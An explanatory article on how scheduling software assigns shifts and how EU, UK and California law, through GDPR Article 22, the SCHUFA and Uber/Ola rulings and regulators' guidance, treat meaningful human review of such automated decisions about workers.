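# Human oversight of automated decisions about consumers and workers, and how it applies to AI scheduling and staffing

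## How scheduling software works and where a person can intervene

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people supervise, correct or stop software that makes decisions affecting other people. Lenders use such software to accept or refuse applicants, delivery platforms use it to suspend couriers, and shops and factories use it to decide who works when. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require a human role in some of these decisions, as do some AI suppliers' terms and some collective agreements, which are contracts between a union and an employer or employers' body that set terms for a group of workers. Under some of these rules, a person must make the decision. Under others, someone only has to review it after a complaint, or monitor the system and be able to switch it off.

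An automated decision, broadly defined, is an outcome affecting someone that software produces or largely determines, though individual statutes define the term more narrowly. In human review, a person who can change such a decision examines it. In an override, that person replaces the software's output with a different decision. Both ideas are easy to apply to a refused loan, because there is an applicant, a refusal and a file to reopen. They are harder to apply to work schedules, because much of what matters happens before the software assigns shifts to particular workers. If the software lowers Friday's requirement from eight cashiers to seven, someone loses a shift, but nobody can yet tell who.

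### From a forecast to a named worker

Scheduling software is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating or disciplining workers. The OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term to include full and partial automation, with or without AI. Scheduling with this software usually involves five steps.

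1. **Demand forecast.** From past sales, the season, the weather, bookings or promotions, the software estimates how much work will arrive in each hour or quarter of an hour. The unit depends on the business: transactions, phone calls, patients, pallets.
2. **Staffing level.** A labour standard (so many transactions per cashier per hour) turns the forecast into a number of people, with particular skills, for each period.
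3. **Shift construction.** The software converts those hourly numbers into shifts with start times, end times and breaks. Four-hour shifts follow the peaks closely. Eight-hour shifts leave slack in the quiet hours, and many workers prefer them.
4. **Shift assignment.** Particular workers get particular shifts.
5. **Changes during the day.** Someone calls in sick, a delivery comes late, rain empties the shop. The software updates the forecast and may offer extra hours, move breaks or propose sending people home early.

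Each step takes the previous step's result as fixed, so a manager who swaps two names at the assignment step changes who works but not how many people work.

In a factory, staff scheduling starts earlier, with the production schedule, which sets out what the plant makes, when and on which line. Planning software builds this schedule from customer orders, stocks of materials and machine capacity. Every line needs a crew of a certain size and skill, so the plan implies a staffing level for each shift. Some planners treat the available workforce as a limit and schedule only what the present crews can run. Others let the software schedule the orders first and look for workers afterwards, so a change to the production plan can by itself create or remove working hours.

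### The optimisation problem

Shift construction and assignment together make a textbook optimisation problem. In words: find the cheapest set of assignments that puts enough people in every period, using only workers who have the right skills and are available, within the legal limits on hours and rest. In symbols:

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{s} c_{is}\,x_{is} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\;\sum_{s \text{ covering } t} x_{is} \;\ge\; d_t \quad \text{for every period } t$$

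Here $x_{is}$ is 1 if worker $i$ works shift $s$ and 0 if not, $c_{is}$ is the employer's cost for that assignment, and $d_t$ is the staffing level for period $t$. The software may set $x_{is}$ to 1 only if the worker has the skills for the shift, is free to work it, and would still have lawful total hours and rest periods.

The staffing level $d_t$ is a fixed input. If it is set at seven cashiers, solving the problem gives the cheapest way to supply seven but cannot show whether seven are too few.

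Wages also often don't determine who gets a shift. There are 792 ways to pick seven people out of twelve, and if all twelve earn the same hourly rate, all 792 cost the same. Employers can add penalties to the cost, such as for breaking up someone's weekend or giving a shift to a worker with a poor attendance record. Where pay is equal, even small penalties determine who works. One coefficient among hundreds in the software can therefore set a personnel policy.

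Scheduling software does not have to use AI. Machine learning can do the forecasting, while mathematical optimisation or a simple ranking rule does the assignment. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* points out that AI regulation, such as the EU AI Act, therefore covers only some of the tools that manage workers.

### A shop and a factory

A hypothetical shop expects 480 transactions in one hour on Friday. At a target of 60 transactions per cashier, it needs 8 cashiers. Head office then raises the target to 70. The software divides 480 by 70, gets 6.9, and rounds up to 7 cashiers. Each cashier now handles about 69 transactions in that hour instead of 60.

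Twelve workers are available. The software ranks them, partly by an attendance score, and gives shifts to the top seven. Five go without, one more than under the old target. The worker ranked eighth loses a shift because of two separate decisions, the target that removed the eighth shift and the score that put her eighth. If she shows that the score is wrong and moves up to sixth, she gets a shift but the worker who was seventh loses one, because correcting the ranking does not restore the eighth shift.

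In a hypothetical factory, the planning system moves a customer's order to Saturday, perhaps because a component will arrive late. The production line needs a crew of 14, so the move creates a Saturday shift for 14 people. Some may welcome the extra pay and others will have weekend plans, but the system may hold data only on orders, stocks and machine capacities, not on workers. A separate program or a supervisor later assigns people to the 14 places.

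### Four ways to put a person in

De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of automation in their study for the European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. In assisted management, the software supplies information, such as a dashboard of performance figures, and the manager interprets it. In augmented management, the software produces a proposal, such as a set of shifts, which a manager reviews and approves before it becomes final. In automated management, the software acts with little or no human intervention, as when a platform allocates jobs to couriers. According to the study, many of the systems that companies now use assist or augment managers and are not fully automated.

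Those levels measure how much the software does. Judging oversight also requires knowing when a person can step in and on whose behalf, so it helps to distinguish four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | In the shop | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides.** The output has no effect until someone adopts it. | The shop manager approves or changes the list of shifts before staff see it. A regional manager accepts or refuses the rise from 60 to 70. | A production planner confirms or refuses the move to Saturday. |
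| **A person reviews on request.** The output takes effect, and someone it affects can ask for a second look. | A worker without a shift contests her attendance score. | A worker on the Saturday list asks for release from it. |
| **A person supervises the running system.** Someone watches results as they build up and can adjust or stop the software. | An operations manager tracks queues, missed breaks and who keeps going without shifts, and can restore the old target. | A plant manager tracks how often orders move to weekends and can block further moves. |
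| **Worker representatives control design or use.** | A union negotiates the range of permitted targets and whether attendance may count at all. | A works council, the body that employees elect to represent them in a firm, agrees the conditions for creating a weekend shift. |

Approval in advance probably gives a person the most power over a single decision, but how much power depends on the step at which the person approves. A shop manager who receives a finished list for seven cashiers can swap names without ever seeing the figure of 70. The power to change a schedule also does not guarantee a better one, and researchers have tested whether it leads to one by studying managers' overrides.

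Review on request works only if someone knows that a decision was made and has a reason to contest it. The worker ranked eighth meets both conditions if the shop tells her about the score. No single worker is in quite the same position to contest the target, because it cut the group's total hours and raised the pace for the seven who did work. Review can also come too late. If the shop publishes Friday's shifts on Wednesday and the reviewer answers the following Monday, the worker can get compensation or a later shift, but not the Friday shift.

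A supervisor can see patterns across workers that don't show up in individual cases. One worker's three Fridays without work might be bad luck, but if every worker who has taken sick leave got no work on those same Fridays, that would suggest the score counts illness as absenteeism. The supervisor can then change the weighting for everybody. The change may come too late for workers who have already lost pay, and supervision alone gives them no right to an answer.

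Representatives can influence the labour standard, the ranking criteria and the rules for Saturday work before the software applies them. Some experimental evidence supports involving them. In an OECD working paper, Milanez ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives were able to agree on a design that they judged kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. The evidence is limited because the experiment was a simulation, it covered only three firms in a country where works councils are familiar, and the participants judged the result themselves.

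People disagree about how much say representatives need for it to count as control. A 2026 commentary in Social Europe argues that workers who learn how a system works only shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it, and that bargaining has to cover its introduction, its design and any substantial later change. The concern is that employers normally negotiate pay, working time and targets, but can avoid doing so by buying software in which the vendor has already set them. In the shop, an agreement that the target may not exceed 65 without the union's consent would give representatives control, whereas a notice that it will be 70 from Monday would only inform them.

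### How common these systems are

The most quoted figures come from the OECD employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It listed 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers and counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one. By that measure, 90% of managers in the United States worked for adopting firms, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The number of tools per firm differs even more. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of the US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

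These numbers are of little use for judging how common scheduling software is. "Allocate work schedules" is one of the 15 uses, but the published summary gives only a combined rate for it and three other uses that instruct workers, which is 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan. The definition is also very wide and includes software that only collects data about workers. There is little to check the U.S. managers' answers against, because employers there generally have no duty to disclose such systems to the public or to regulators, as Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* notes.

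Other surveys give very different figures. De Micheli and colleagues compare four from 2024. Two surveys of workers found that 42.3% and 51.3% were exposed to algorithmic management, while two surveys of firms found that 14.5% and 79% used it. Part of the gap comes from wording. One questionnaire referred to "a computer programme" that monitors performance, another to "machines, systems or computers", and the OECD's referred to software that partially or fully automates the task. A firm can also own a tool that affects only a few of its staff. Country rankings differ too. Denmark has the highest exposure in one of the worker surveys, at 70.1%, but is below the EU average in the other.

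Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report from the EU agency for living and working conditions, found that a computer program determines the working hours of 10% of EU employees, allocates tasks for 18% and monitors performance for 19%. These figures come from employees' answers to a 2024 survey, conducted through face-to-face interviews with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries (Eurofound, *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*, 2026). Software that records hours rather than setting them is more common. In a survey of over 70,000 workers published by the European Commission (2025), 37% said their employer used AI or other tools to monitor working time.

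The newest employer figures are from a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, which the Commission released in October 2026. The poll counted both tools that automate decisions and tools that only recommend. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reported that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. It gave a figure of 30% for use in logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gave the percentages for each use as shares of the companies that use the tools. On that basis, roughly 13% of the surveyed companies use them for logistics, planning or scheduling, and fewer for scheduling alone. EUbusiness instead gave the 30% as a share of the companies interviewed, which cannot be right if it means all of them, because the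 matching figure for customer service is 47%, more than the 42% that use the technology at all.

In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions. Press reports disagree about what the poll found on full automation. EUbusiness wrote that 2% of decisions are fully automated, while the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* wrote that 2% of companies use fully automated systems. The answers come from employers, and a company whose manager approves the software's list every week without opening it could truthfully be among the 90%. Of the managers in the OECD survey whose firms use algorithmic management, 28% named unclear accountability for a wrong decision as a problem, more than named any other.

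## When a decision counts as automated and as significant for a person

The main rule on automated decisions in European data protection law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It applies only to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, that have a significant effect on a person. A significant effect is a legal effect or one of similar weight, such as loss of income or of access to credit. When a manager approves a list of shifts without opening it, she has formally made a decision, but the law may treat it as the software's. In that case, the workers on the list may be able to demand that a person review it, whereas they have no special right to challenge a decision the law treats as the manager's.

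### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 already restricted decisions that judge a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile, as long as it was not the only basis. The word "solely" in today's law comes from this weaker rule.

In 1995 an EU directive extended the idea to all member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. Each country wrote its own version into national law. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly across the EU. Its Article 22 keeps the basic rule, adds explicit consent as an exception, and includes a right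 to human intervention, which the directive did not mention.

### What Article 22 requires

The Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case that lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The effect must also concern "him or her", so the decision has to be about an individual. Giving Friday's shift to one worker and not another fits that description, but a staffing level fits it much less easily because the employer sets it before anyone is named.

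The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision may include a "measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. Under that reading, a decision does not have to be a formal notice or the final step in a procedure.

The GDPR does not define "solely" either. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's output with no actual influence on the result. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

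A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when a company cancels a contract. Under the same guidelines, whether another effect carries similar weight depends on how far the decision alters a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines mention the denial of a job opportunity but set no threshold in euros or hours, so it is unclear whether small, repeated losses of work qualify.

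Lawyers long disagreed about how Article 22 affects a decision that meets all its conditions. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, asked whether the article prohibits such decisions or only gives people a right to object. In SCHUFA, the Court held that it prohibits them, and that nobody has to invoke the prohibition. An employer therefore needs an exception before it switches on a system that makes such decisions.

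The three exceptions are decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees depend on their employer and can rarely refuse freely, so employers will mostly rely on the contract exception. A ride-hailing platform that matches thousands of drivers and passengers an hour can plausibly argue that automation is necessary, but this will be harder to argue for a shop with twelve workers whose manager used to write the rota.

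Even when the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain safeguards, and the Court held in SCHUFA that these include at least the same three rights. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

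Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or union membership. The organisation then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An attendance score that counts sick leave could fall under this rule, regardless of the contract's terms.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

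If the Court had accepted the agency's argument that it decided nothing, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either the agency or the lender. The agency knew how it had produced the score but would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender made the decision without knowing how the score was produced.

In December 2023 the Court held that the score could itself be the decision. A calculated probability falls within the broad meaning of "decision", and SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low, as the German court that referred the case had found. Calculating a score therefore falls under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

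The Court used the bank's reliance on the score to show that the effect was significant. It did not ask whether a bank employee had examined the application carefully. Under its reasoning, her review hardly matters because the decision at issue was complete before she received the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering decisions in which a human takes part but follows the score almost every time.

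It is less clear how far the ruling extends. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relied on the referring court's description of what banks do. The Court was also worried about evasion in a three-party case, where one company made the score and another used it. A shop that both calculates an attendance score and assigns the shifts cannot use a separate company to evade the rules. Still, the Court's broad definition of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties, and a ranking that fixes who works on Friday determines the outcome at least as firmly as a credit score does. A court could well treat the ranking as the decision, though SCHUFA does not settle the point.

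### The Uber and Ola judgments

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the allocation of work. On 4 April 2023 it gave three judgments on requests for information by drivers for Uber and for Ola, another ride-hailing company. The district court had ruled on the same disputes in 2021, and Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described its Ola ruling as the first in which a Dutch court required a company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. The 2021 outcome was more favourable to Uber, but the Court of Appeal reversed much of it.

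Uber's "batched matching" system pairs waiting drivers with passengers. The district court accepted that the system had some influence on drivers' work but saw no legal or similarly significant effect. The appeal court disagreed and treated ride allocation as automated decision-making that significantly affects drivers, whose income depends on the rides they get.

The court reached the same result for Uber's upfront pricing, which calculates the price before the trip, and for drivers' average ratings. According to a statement by the drivers' side, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber had to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiling to set pay and prices.

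Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case. The court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about how it used both in allocating work and fares. It did not exempt an intermediate score merely because another step followed, and the Court of Justice later took the same approach.

**Deactivation.** Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation case. Uber said that employees on its risk team had investigated and made the decisions, and the district court believed it. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that these employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge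 they had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* uses the ruling to list what genuine human involvement should include, and courts and regulators have since identified more elements.

The deactivation ruling shows that the company bears the risk when evidence about the human's role is missing. Uber lost because it did not explain enough about its risk team's work, which it could see and the drivers could not.

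The ruling on ride allocation matters more for scheduling. One ride is worth far less than one shift, so the finding of a significant effect makes sense only if allocation counts as a continuing practice that shapes a driver's income. Shift assignment can also be a continuing practice that shapes a worker's income.

These disputes were about information, so the judgments mainly settled what the companies had to disclose and did not oblige either company to allocate rides differently. They come from one national court and do not bind courts elsewhere. The court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000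 for each further day.

### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

They now let a company rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, when it makes solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The company no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, so an attendance score that draws on health records would need explicit consent or a narrow legal ground. A shop whose score uses only punctuality could automate its rota without either.

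In exchange, the company must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In most British cases, the protection therefore comes after the decision.

The Act also puts into statute a meaning that EU regulators and courts have had to read into "solely". A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant. That could give employers and workers certainty, or it could let a government narrow the rule without a new Act.

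### The EU's proposed amendment

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. The new wording would specify when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

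The three grounds would stay the same, so the new phrasing alone might change few cases. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the new phrasing could remove that reason for reading the grounds narrowly.

A second change would probably matter more to employers. Under the proposal, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could take it just as well. The shop with twelve workers could then claim the contract exception even though its manager used to write the rota. EDRi expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services. Workers would keep the right to human intervention after a decision, but EDRi fears that this right would become a formality.

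The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have wavered on this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a later draft that restored the language of a right in recital 38, which is part of the preamble. Under the same recital, a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. In June, the Council presidency's list of the draft's GDPR simplifications, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), did not include Article 22.

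EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament settles its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until both adopt a common text, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

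| | EU law in force | Commission's proposal | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solely automated decision with a significant effect** | Unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent supports it | Lawful if a contract, a law or explicit consent supports it | Lawful on most ordinary grounds, with stricter rules for sensitive data |
| **A person could take the decision just as well** | Weakens the claim that automation is necessary for a contract | Does not weaken that claim | Usually irrelevant |
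| **Rights afterwards** | Human intervention, a hearing for the person's view, a way to contest | The same | The same, plus information about the decision |

Changing Article 22 could also affect laws that build on it. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that platform workers would formally keep the protections of their own directive but could lose some of the information they need to use them.

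### Three cases from the shop

Suppose the shop worker the software ranked eighth usually works four five-hour shifts a week. No person checks the ranking. One week she loses her Friday shift.

This is a solely automated decision about her, but it is unclear whether its effect is significant enough. If her contract guarantees 20 hours, the shop may owe her the pay anyway, and she can claim it under the contract without relying on data protection law. If the contract guarantees no hours, the lost shift changes none of her rights, so she would have to show that it affected her about as seriously as such a change would. She has lost a quarter of that week's hours but only about 6% of a month's. One such loss is probably not enough, unless it affects something larger, such as her eligibility for a benefit.

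Now suppose she loses the Friday shift every week for six months. Her hours fall from 20 to 15 a week, a total loss of 130 hours. Losing a quarter of her income for half a year is hard to call insignificant. The employer can reply that it made 26 separate decisions, each too small to count, and Article 22 does refer to "a decision" in the singular.

There are two good arguments for counting a worker's weekly losses of hours together when judging whether the effect on her is significant. Following SCHUFA, if an attendance score almost always determines who works on Friday, the score is itself the decision, and its effect is the whole loss. The Amsterdam court also treated ride allocation as significant, although no single ride could have been. Neither court has ruled on a shop rota, but assessing each week separately would let an employer avoid the rule by spreading a large loss over many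 weeks. The worker would still have to show that the software's ranking caused her loss. If everyone's hours fell because head office raised the number of transactions per cashier, her score would explain little of it.

In the third case, the software sends the finished rota to the shop manager, who approves it each week without reading it and so has no influence on who works. Under the 2018 guidelines and the Uber deactivation judgment, the rota is most likely still solely automated. The wording of the British statute leads to the same result. Article 22 then applies to the workers whom the rota significantly affects, who may be only one or two of the twelve.

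Small changes to the facts make it much harder to tell whether a decision is automated. The manager may read the list, check it for clashes with school hours, move one parent's shift, and approve it. She has then reviewed availability but not the attendance score. Because a rota contains a separate outcome for each worker, her involvement could be meaningful for that parent but not for the worker ranked eighth.

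### Whether "solely" makes the right easy to avoid

Critics of Article 22 have long said that the word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. Case law has made the crudest form of this, having someone approve decisions without reading them, risky. The employer may have to prove what the approver did, since the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate their own compliance, and Uber lost its case because it failed to do so. SCHUFA partly closes another way around the rule by treating the score itself as the decision.

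These judgments do not resolve a broader objection about software that only proposes a rota. A manager who honestly considers each proposal and accepts nearly all of them has taken the decisions herself, so Article 22 does not protect the workers, even though the software may have shaped every result. SCHUFA helps them only if a court can identify a score on which she draws strongly.

A high agreement rate is weak evidence of whether a manager reviews the software's proposals. She may accept 98% of them because she never looks, or because the software has already accounted for availability, skills and rest periods and leaves little to correct. A court that inferred automation from the rate alone would penalise employers whose software works well, but if it ignored the rate, it would have to rely on the manager's own account of how carefully she checked.

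Removing "solely" would solve this but make the prohibition unworkable, because almost every rota now passes through some software, if only a spreadsheet that adds up hours. The word also gives employers a reason to involve a person before the decision is made, which is useful if that person properly considers the decision. A more promising approach is to keep the prohibition for solely automated decisions and give people a right to have decisions reviewed when software merely supports them, as the EU has done for platform workers.

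## What makes a human review more than a formality

To judge whether a human review is meaningful, regulators consider whether the reviewer can change the result, understands the software, sees the relevant facts and reasons, has enough time, and can disagree without harming her own position. Neither EU nor UK data protection law sets a minimum review time or a minimum number of decisions she must change.

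### The wording of the official texts

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The document gives more practical detail than the 2018 guidelines on Article 22. It describes cases in which oversight failed and sets out conditions for making it work, but offers no legal interpretation.

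The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026).

California defines "human involvement" in binding regulations, which have been in force since 1 January 2026 according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. A reviewer must meet all three parts of the definition, which the National Law Review reproduces.

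| Condition | EU guidelines of 2018 | EDPS | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | "authority and competence to change the decision" | Able to override the system when appropriate | "discretion and authority to alter the decision" | "authority to make or change the decision" |
| **Competence** | Part of the same phrase | Training and, where needed, expertise in the field | "suitably trained and qualified" | "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" |
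| **Facts and reasons** | "all the relevant data" | Information needed to understand and evaluate the decision | "the relevant data and factors" | The output and "any other information that is relevant" |
| **Time** | Only implied | "appropriate and sufficient time for review" | Not a listed criterion | Not mentioned |
| **Freedom from pressure** | Not mentioned | No fear of "implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding | Not a listed criterion | Not mentioned |

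Only the EDPS explicitly addresses the time reviewers have and the pressure they are under, and its paper has no legal force. Both are still relevant elsewhere, because the ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive and a reviewer who has no time to look at the data has not considered it. But an employer who reads California's definition literally could conclude that a competent manager with full access is enough, regardless of time or pressure.

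Adequate human involvement matters a great deal in California because the automated-decision rules don't apply at all to a tool that has it, as the employment law firm Littler points out.

### How each condition can fail

Reviewers need both the formal authority to override an automated decision and the practical ability to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

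How much competence a reviewer needs depends on the task. A shop manager needs to know what the attendance score counts and that the forecast has no information about next week's roadworks outside the door, but she doesn't have to follow the mathematics of the optimisation. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system was wrong. California requires a reviewer who can interpret the output but leaves the training to the business. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that businesses "may consider" policies and training for these tools. It also removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from its rules on risk assessments.

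A reviewer who sees only an attendance score of 62 can confirm that it is below the cutoff of 70. To check whether the score is right, she needs to see the absences it was based on, and perhaps information the software lacked, such as a shift swap that a supervisor approved by phone.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgment involved. The EDPS notes that confirming a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, a manager checking a rota can see in seconds that a worker is on leave, but needs longer to decide whether it is fair to leave someone without a Friday shift for the fourth time.

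Targets can put pressure on reviewers even when nobody threatens them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff formally had to validate the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. The ICO addressed pressure on reviewers in a 2019 blog post, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

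The EDPS also asks for "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer tries to prevent unfair or harmful results. An auditor cannot inspect intentions, so they would have to look at what the employer rewards.

### Approval, review after a complaint, sampling and stopping

Employers sometimes describe all four of these as having "a human in the loop", but none of them can stand in for the others.

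Whether a decision is solely automated depends partly on whether a person approves it before it takes effect. The ICO gives two workplace examples. In one, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the rate, so the decision is solely automated. In the other, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness, but an HR manager reviews the data before she issues a warning, so the decision has meaningful human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

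Review after a complaint protects someone who has already received a solely automated decision, so an employer can't cite its complaints procedure as proof that a person was involved from the start. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for a reviewer who has access to all the data the system used and considers any evidence the worker adds. The employer has up to a month to act on the request, or three months if it is complex, which is much too slow for a dispute about next week's shift. California sets a separate standard for the person who hears an appeal. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, this reviewer too must be able to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision.

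In sampling, a reviewer checks a selection of decisions for quality. This is good at finding common faults but does little to protect individuals. If a reviewer checks 15 of 300 shift assignments at random and 30 of the 300 are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 80%. If only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 5%. The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Spot checks also do not satisfy the right to human intervention, which the affected person has to be able to trigger.

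Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, which limits further damage. But someone who can only switch the software off cannot correct one worker's shift, and will hesitate to do so if the shop has no other way to produce a rota in time.

### Three hundred shifts in twenty minutes

Suppose a supermarket's software assigns 300 five-hour shifts a week to 60 workers. The manager gets the list on Wednesday and has 20 minutes to review it before the shop publishes it, or four seconds per shift. Each line gives a name, a day, and start and end times. She understands the software and may change any line, and nobody penalizes her for doing so.

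The reviewer has authority and competence, and the only pressure on her to agree is the deadline. But she lacks the facts and reasons she needs, because the list leaves out the attendance scores and includes only the shifts that were assigned. If a worker received three shifts instead of her usual four, the list shows those three but not the one she lost.

She also doesn't have enough time. Spending one minute on each assignment would take five hours. Reviewing the list worker by worker would make more sense, because fairness usually depends on someone's whole week, but that would still leave only 20 seconds for each person.

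The manager's approval most likely does not count as human involvement under California's definition, because she can't review and analyse an assignment and other relevant information in four seconds. The 2018 guidelines and the ICO's draft should lead to the same result for any worker the rota significantly affects. The employer could reply that most of the 300 lines repeat last week's and need no thought, which is a reasonable argument for directing her attention to the lines that do need thought.

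**Only flagged shifts are shown.** If the software shows the manager only the 15 flagged shifts out of 300, she has 80 seconds for each. With the right information on screen, that could be enough for a real review of those 15, but the other 285 get no review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar case from recruitment, in which a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but she concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated.

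Much therefore depends on what triggers a flag. If the software flags only missing skills and short rest periods, it will never flag the worker who keeps losing her Friday shift. A flag for any fall in hours since the previous week would alert the manager once, when she drops from 20 hours to 15, but it would disappear the following week when her hours stay at 15. Comparing her hours with her usual hours before the change would keep the flag visible to the manager.

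The supermarket could also accept that the unflagged assignments are automated and follow the rules for solely automated decisions. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards for such decisions to everyone unless they can confidently tell which people the decisions significantly affect.

If the system displays its reasons, the manager again sees all 300 assignments, each now with a 15-word explanation, for a total of 4,500 words. At 240 words a minute, she would need almost 19 of her 20 minutes just to read the explanations, leaving about one minute to check them. If she reviewed only 15 flagged shifts, reading their explanations would take about a minute and leave 19 for checking.

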